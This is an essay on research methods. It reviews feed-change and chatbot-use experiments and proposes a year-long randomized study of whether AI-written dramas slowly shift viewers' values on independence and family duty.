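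Dropout distorts results most when it differs between the groups. Suppose dramas in which independent people end up happy don't change anyone's values, but 3% of the audience find them irritating and quit the study. If the quitters cared about independence 1 SD less than average, the average among the remaining viewers would be 0.03 SD higher. That false effect is almost as large as the effect in the chatbot experiment. Researchers can check for it by comparing the first answers of the people who stayed in each group.

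Viewers also choose what they watch, so researchers can assign stories at random but can't make people watch them. If only half of a group watches, the average effect falls by half, and the study needs four times as many people to detect it. Leaving out everyone who didn't watch would make the groups different again, because the people who kept watching probably liked the stories' outlook.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that what people choose to watch and how it influences them can reinforce each other. Viewing and fear seemed to do so among the pupils Gerbner's team followed. A viewer's choice of a tenth drama may therefore be partly a result of watching the first. A survey that adjusts for her current tastes would remove some of the effect it was meant to measure.

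Values may be changing anyway, as attitudes to forced marriage did in the Tanzanian comparison villages. A randomly chosen comparison group accounts for that change, but not for influence spreading between people. If viewers influence friends in the comparison group, the gap between the groups shrinks. Detecting a gap a quarter smaller would take about 1.8 times as many people. This spread is also part of the effect on a country, so an experiment that compares individuals could underestimate what happens when everybody watches.

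Developers replace their models every few months, so the stories people see may change during a two-year study. And once AI entertainment reaches everyone, there is no unexposed group left for comparison. Researchers could still compare people who see different AI stories, which is a good reason to study particular slants in those stories instead of AI entertainment as a whole.

Li and colleagues rightly argue that such difficulties make slow harms easy to neglect and are not evidence that the harms are absent. But the difficulties aren't evidence of harm either.

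### Long experiments with news and social media

Researchers have already changed what thousands of people see online for months at a time. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 American Facebook users from late September to late December 2020. For half of them, Facebook moved posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics lower in the feed. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, or about 92 posts a day, compared with 53.7%, or about 143 a day, for the other half.

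The researchers surveyed users after the presidential election, while the change was still in place. They found no measurable effect on any of eight political outcomes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. After weighting the sample to resemble Facebook's users, they could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. For dislike of the other party, the unweighted sample could detect an effect as small as 0.019 SD. Without users' answers to earlier surveys, the formula gives 0.037 SD for groups of that size, so those answers again roughly halved the smallest detectable effect.

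This is good evidence that three months of a substantially different feed can leave adults' political attitudes almost unchanged. It is weaker evidence about entertainment, because politics and news each made up only about 7% of a typical user's feed. For ethical reasons, the researchers also removed like-minded posts instead of adding them, and removing an influence may not undo its effects over the previous ten years. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design can't capture effects that accumulate over years, and recommend longer experiments or ones with new users. They found no sign that the effect varied with age or with how long someone had been on Facebook.

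A related experiment replaced the ranking algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), users then spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that neither this change nor cutting reshared posts altered political attitudes. But the drop in time spent shows a problem that a test of AI dramas could also have. If people who can't get AI dramas simply watch less, the study will measure the effect of watching less as well as the effect of AI authorship.

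Two political scientists changed people's viewing much more drastically in a trial summarised in *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025). They recruited regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, who rarely watched its rival CNN. Fortune (2022) reports that there were 763 of them and that they typically watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. In September 2020 the researchers paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them to check that they did. CJR (2022) reports that these viewers watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

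They did change their minds on some things. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that they became 7 percentage points more likely than the other Fox viewers to support voting by post, and 6 points more likely to think that other countries had controlled the pandemic better. They also thought worse of Donald Trump but didn't change their party loyalty. Afterwards, most went back to Fox. Many of the effects seem to have disappeared, although Kalla considers the later data inconclusive.

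The trial shows that a month of different television can change even committed viewers' opinions, and suggests that those opinions shift back when the viewers resume their old viewing. That would be expected if steady exposure maintains people's opinions, but it could equally be that the viewers had firm opinions and chose a channel to match. PolitiFact reported that Broockman told an audience that partisan media have power partly because their viewers don't want to watch alternatives. Researchers therefore have to pay people to watch something they wouldn't choose. The CNN viewing cost about $380 a person for the month, so a year of it for 4,900 people would cost more than $20 million.

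### Following people who use AI

The longitudinal studies of AI published in 2026 are shorter or smaller than the Facebook experiment, and they measure people's relationship with AI, not their wider values. The most useful is *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026). Working with OpenAI, they asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

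Over the month, the share who would choose an AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose by 11.6 points among people assigned personal subjects and 9.5 points among those who chose their own, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones. All three groups had the same instructions about how long to talk, so the subject of the conversations mattered, not only using a chatbot. But people were judging something they had been using, and may just have learned that it was better at such conversations than they had thought. That would be a much smaller change than a shift in how much they valued independence or loyalty.

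In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, whether or not it used personal information about them. By the end they were also more accepting of people seeking friendship from chatbots. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day. The study was designed to detect differences of 0.30 SD between groups, and detecting 0.034 SD would have required nearly 80 times as many people. Almost 10% of those who started had dropped out by the fifth day.

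Suh and colleagues ran the longest follow-up. Of their 114 participants, 69 had used AI every day for social and emotional purposes for five weeks in 2024, while 45 had carried on as usual. A year later, the two groups did not detectably differ in attitudes to AI, dependence on it or social connectedness. But with groups that small, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.54 standard deviations or more, so the result is almost no evidence against a small lasting effect.

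*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews this kind of work and notes that controlled studies typically last only weeks. People may also behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. Records of ordinary use avoid that problem and can cover years, but companies own most of these records, which can't establish cause without a suitable comparison group.

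### Five ways to look for a slow effect

The designs below answer different questions, so no single one would be enough. The figures for randomly assigned stories and platform groups assume a correlation of .8 between earlier and later answers.

| Design | What it could detect | Cost | Ethical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of randomly assigned stories | The effect of a particular lean: 0.034 SD with 4,900 people per group | Millions of dollars, plus stories people want to watch | Deliberately showing people slanted stories |
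| Platform groups held back from AI content | The effect of AI content as a whole: 0.01 SD with 56,500 answers per group | Mostly surveys and lost viewing | Consent, and company control of the data |
| Staggered release by region or language | The effect on whole communities: about 0.08 SD with 50 regions | Delayed income for the company | Slight, if the delay is short |
| Long panels that include young people | How values change alongside viewing, but not the cause: a correlation of .03 with 10,000 people | $4 million to $8 million in payments over ten years | Children's privacy |
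| Repeated audits of stories | A lean in content: a change from 50% to 55% with about 1,560 stories per model version | Low, apart from human coders | Slight, except for private chats |

Researchers can isolate the effect of a story's slant only by assigning stories at random, because they can then keep the genre, the cast and the number of hours the same. With more participants, a large platform could detect much smaller effects. A platform with 60 million users could withhold AI dramas from 1% of them, or 600,000 people, for a year. If a tenth of that group answered surveys before and after, the platform could detect a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. But people in that group could watch AI dramas on another app, and the tenth who answer may not resemble the rest.

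The company would also have to let researchers publish unfavorable results. In the Facebook experiment, Meta agreed in advance that it couldn't block publication, and academics had the final say over the analysis. Researchers can sometimes run experiments without a company's help. The Decoder describes one that re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign and found that ranking affects political hostility. A sample of that size, split in half, could detect an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations, or just under 0.1 if participants' earlier answers predicted their later ones well. This is enough to test a strong change to a feed, but the sample is far too small to detect the effect of a slight lean in the content.

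Releasing a product in some regions first would capture influence that spreads between friends, which a comparison of individuals misses. The drawback is that people in one region share the same news, schools and economy, so 10,000 of them aren't 10,000 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose that 1% of the variation in people's answers lies between regions. However many people the researchers survey in each, they need at least

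15.7 × 0.01 ÷ *d*²

regions per group. That is 16 for an effect of 0.1 SD and 136 for 0.034 SD. Allowing for each region's earlier answers would reduce these numbers, but a release in a handful of languages would still be weak evidence. The Brazilian study of soap operas was informative partly because it had thousands of areas to compare.

A panel study is the only practical way to follow children into adulthood. It should start before the age of 10, because young children were among those who changed in Italy, and survey participants every few months to catch changes that fade quickly. Participants could also donate their viewing histories, so that researchers needn't rely on memory. To separate the effect of viewing from other differences between heavy and light viewers, researchers would need to randomly assign something, such as which library of stories each participant can watch for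 free.

### Why audits and simulated viewers aren't enough

An audit measures what stories portray. Every few months, researchers would give each leading model the same few thousand story requests and collect a sample of the dramas people watch, weighted by viewing time. Coders would then record which characters put themselves first, which put their families first, and how each ends up, much as Gerbner's team did for violence.

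Coders should also record what is missing. Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* describes how partisan news networks can influence viewers by leaving out whatever doesn't suit their side. Similarly, a set of dramas that never criticised large families could still favour small ones by leaving large families out.

An audit can't measure the effect on viewers, because that depends on more than the lean:

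change in viewers ≈ lean of the stories × amount watched × response to each unit of lean.

Researchers can code stories to measure how strongly they favor particular values, and platforms can count the hours people spend watching. But only a study of the viewers can show how much their values change in response, and the change might be zero. For example, viewers may not notice how a selfish brother ends up in a story, or they may admire him anyway.

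That makes audits better at ruling out drift than at confirming it. If AI-generated romances treated family duty just as human-made ones do, with the same average and the same variety, there would be little reason to expect them to change anyone's view of family duty. If they differed, researchers would know which theme to test on people.

AI models could simulate ten years of drama viewing in an afternoon, but they can't replace a long study of real people. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulations become unrealistic as they run for longer, that models given a demographic profile tend to fall back on stereotypes, and that simulations can't reveal risks that don't appear in the models' training data. The last limitation rules out relying on simulation here, because no one has yet observed people after ten years of AI dramas. To find out whether a simulation was accurate to within 0.03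 SD, researchers would have to run the study it was meant to replace. Simulated viewers are still useful for finding confusing survey questions, or scripts that might distress someone, before any real person sees them.

### A study that researchers could run now

The study would test views on how far people should put their own independence ahead of duty to their relatives, a question that comes up in most family dramas. Family size would be a poor choice of topic, because the experiment might lead participants to have a child or decide not to.

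Researchers would offer a free drama app for a year and let people watch as much or as little as they liked. Everyone would see the same genres and basic situations, with AI-made images throughout, so that all the dramas looked alike and carried the same label. The app would randomly give each person one of six libraries:

- **Independence, all year.** The daughter who takes a job abroad thrives, and the son who stays to run his father's shop regrets it.
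- **Duty, all year.** The outcomes are reversed.
- **Independence, last month only.** The stories are balanced for the first eleven months.
- **Duty, last month only.** The stories are again balanced until the final month.
- **AI default.** A model writes the scripts with no instructions about independence or duty.
- **Human-written.** People write the scripts from the same starting situations.

Comparing groups shown stories with opposite leans makes the study more sensitive. If each lean moves its audience by 0.02 SD, the two groups end up 0.04 SD apart. Comparing the all-year groups with the last-month groups shows whether the effect accumulates. Suppose a month of slanted stories moves viewers by 0.01 SD, and 85% of the accumulated shift lasts from one month to the next. At the end of the year, the all-year groups would be 0.11 SD apart and the last-month groups only 0.02 SD. If only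 40% lasted, the gaps would be 0.03 and 0.02 SD, so the extra eleven months would have added only about 0.01 SD.

The study could detect a gap of about 0.04 SD between any two groups if each had 4,000 people at the end of the year and their final answers correlated at .75 with their earlier ones. It could also detect a difference of 0.06 SD between the all-year gap and the last-month gap, which is enough to separate those two cases. If people dropped out at the same rate as in Suh and colleagues' study, it would have to start with about 31,400 people. At $10 per response, seven surveys would cost around $2.2 million, not including recruitment or production of the dramas.

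The surveys would come from a separate polling team, as in Uganda, and would ask about several things:

- **Values.** People would fill in a standard values questionnaire and make choices about work, marriage and the care of elderly parents.
- **Attitudes and perceived norms.** They would say what they think of a person who moves away from an ill parent, and what they expect their neighbours to think.
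- **Behaviour.** They could give part of a payment to a charity that supports family carers or to one that helps young people to study abroad.
- **A check question.** They would give their views on something the dramas never mention, such as nuclear power. If the groups drifted apart on that, dropout would be a likely culprit.

Researchers would ask these questions twice before the dramas began, three times during the year, and again six and twelve months after it ended. They should commit to the later surveys in advance, because to detect slow influence they need to look for small effects that last. Velez and colleagues planned two final surveys but dropped the second when the first showed such a small effect.

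Half of the participants would be aged 16 to 24, with parental consent for those under 18. Everyone would know at the start that the stories might express different outlooks. An independent board could stop the study if it was affecting people's welfare far more than expected, as the researchers could in the Facebook experiment. Research on younger children would have to wait for a panel study, since few parents or ethics boards would agree to a year of slanted stories for an eight-year-old.

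Each of the main views predicts something that the study could contradict.

| View | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Slanted stories shift values | The two all-year groups finish level, with a margin of error of 0.03 SD, so neither lean moved people by more than about 0.015 SD |
| Small effects add up | The all-year groups are no further apart than the last-month groups |
| AI stories cause drift that nobody intended | The AI-default and human-written groups finish with the same averages and the same spread of answers |
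| Any effect is small and brief | The all-year groups differ by 0.1 SD or more on several topics, and at least half of the gap remains six months later |
| AI stories affect people just as human ones do | The AI-default group's average moves away from the human-written group's, or its answers become less varied |

Finally, the researchers would tell people which library they had been given. They would let those who had watched a slanted library try one slanted the opposite way for a few months, then ask whether they still endorsed any change in their views.
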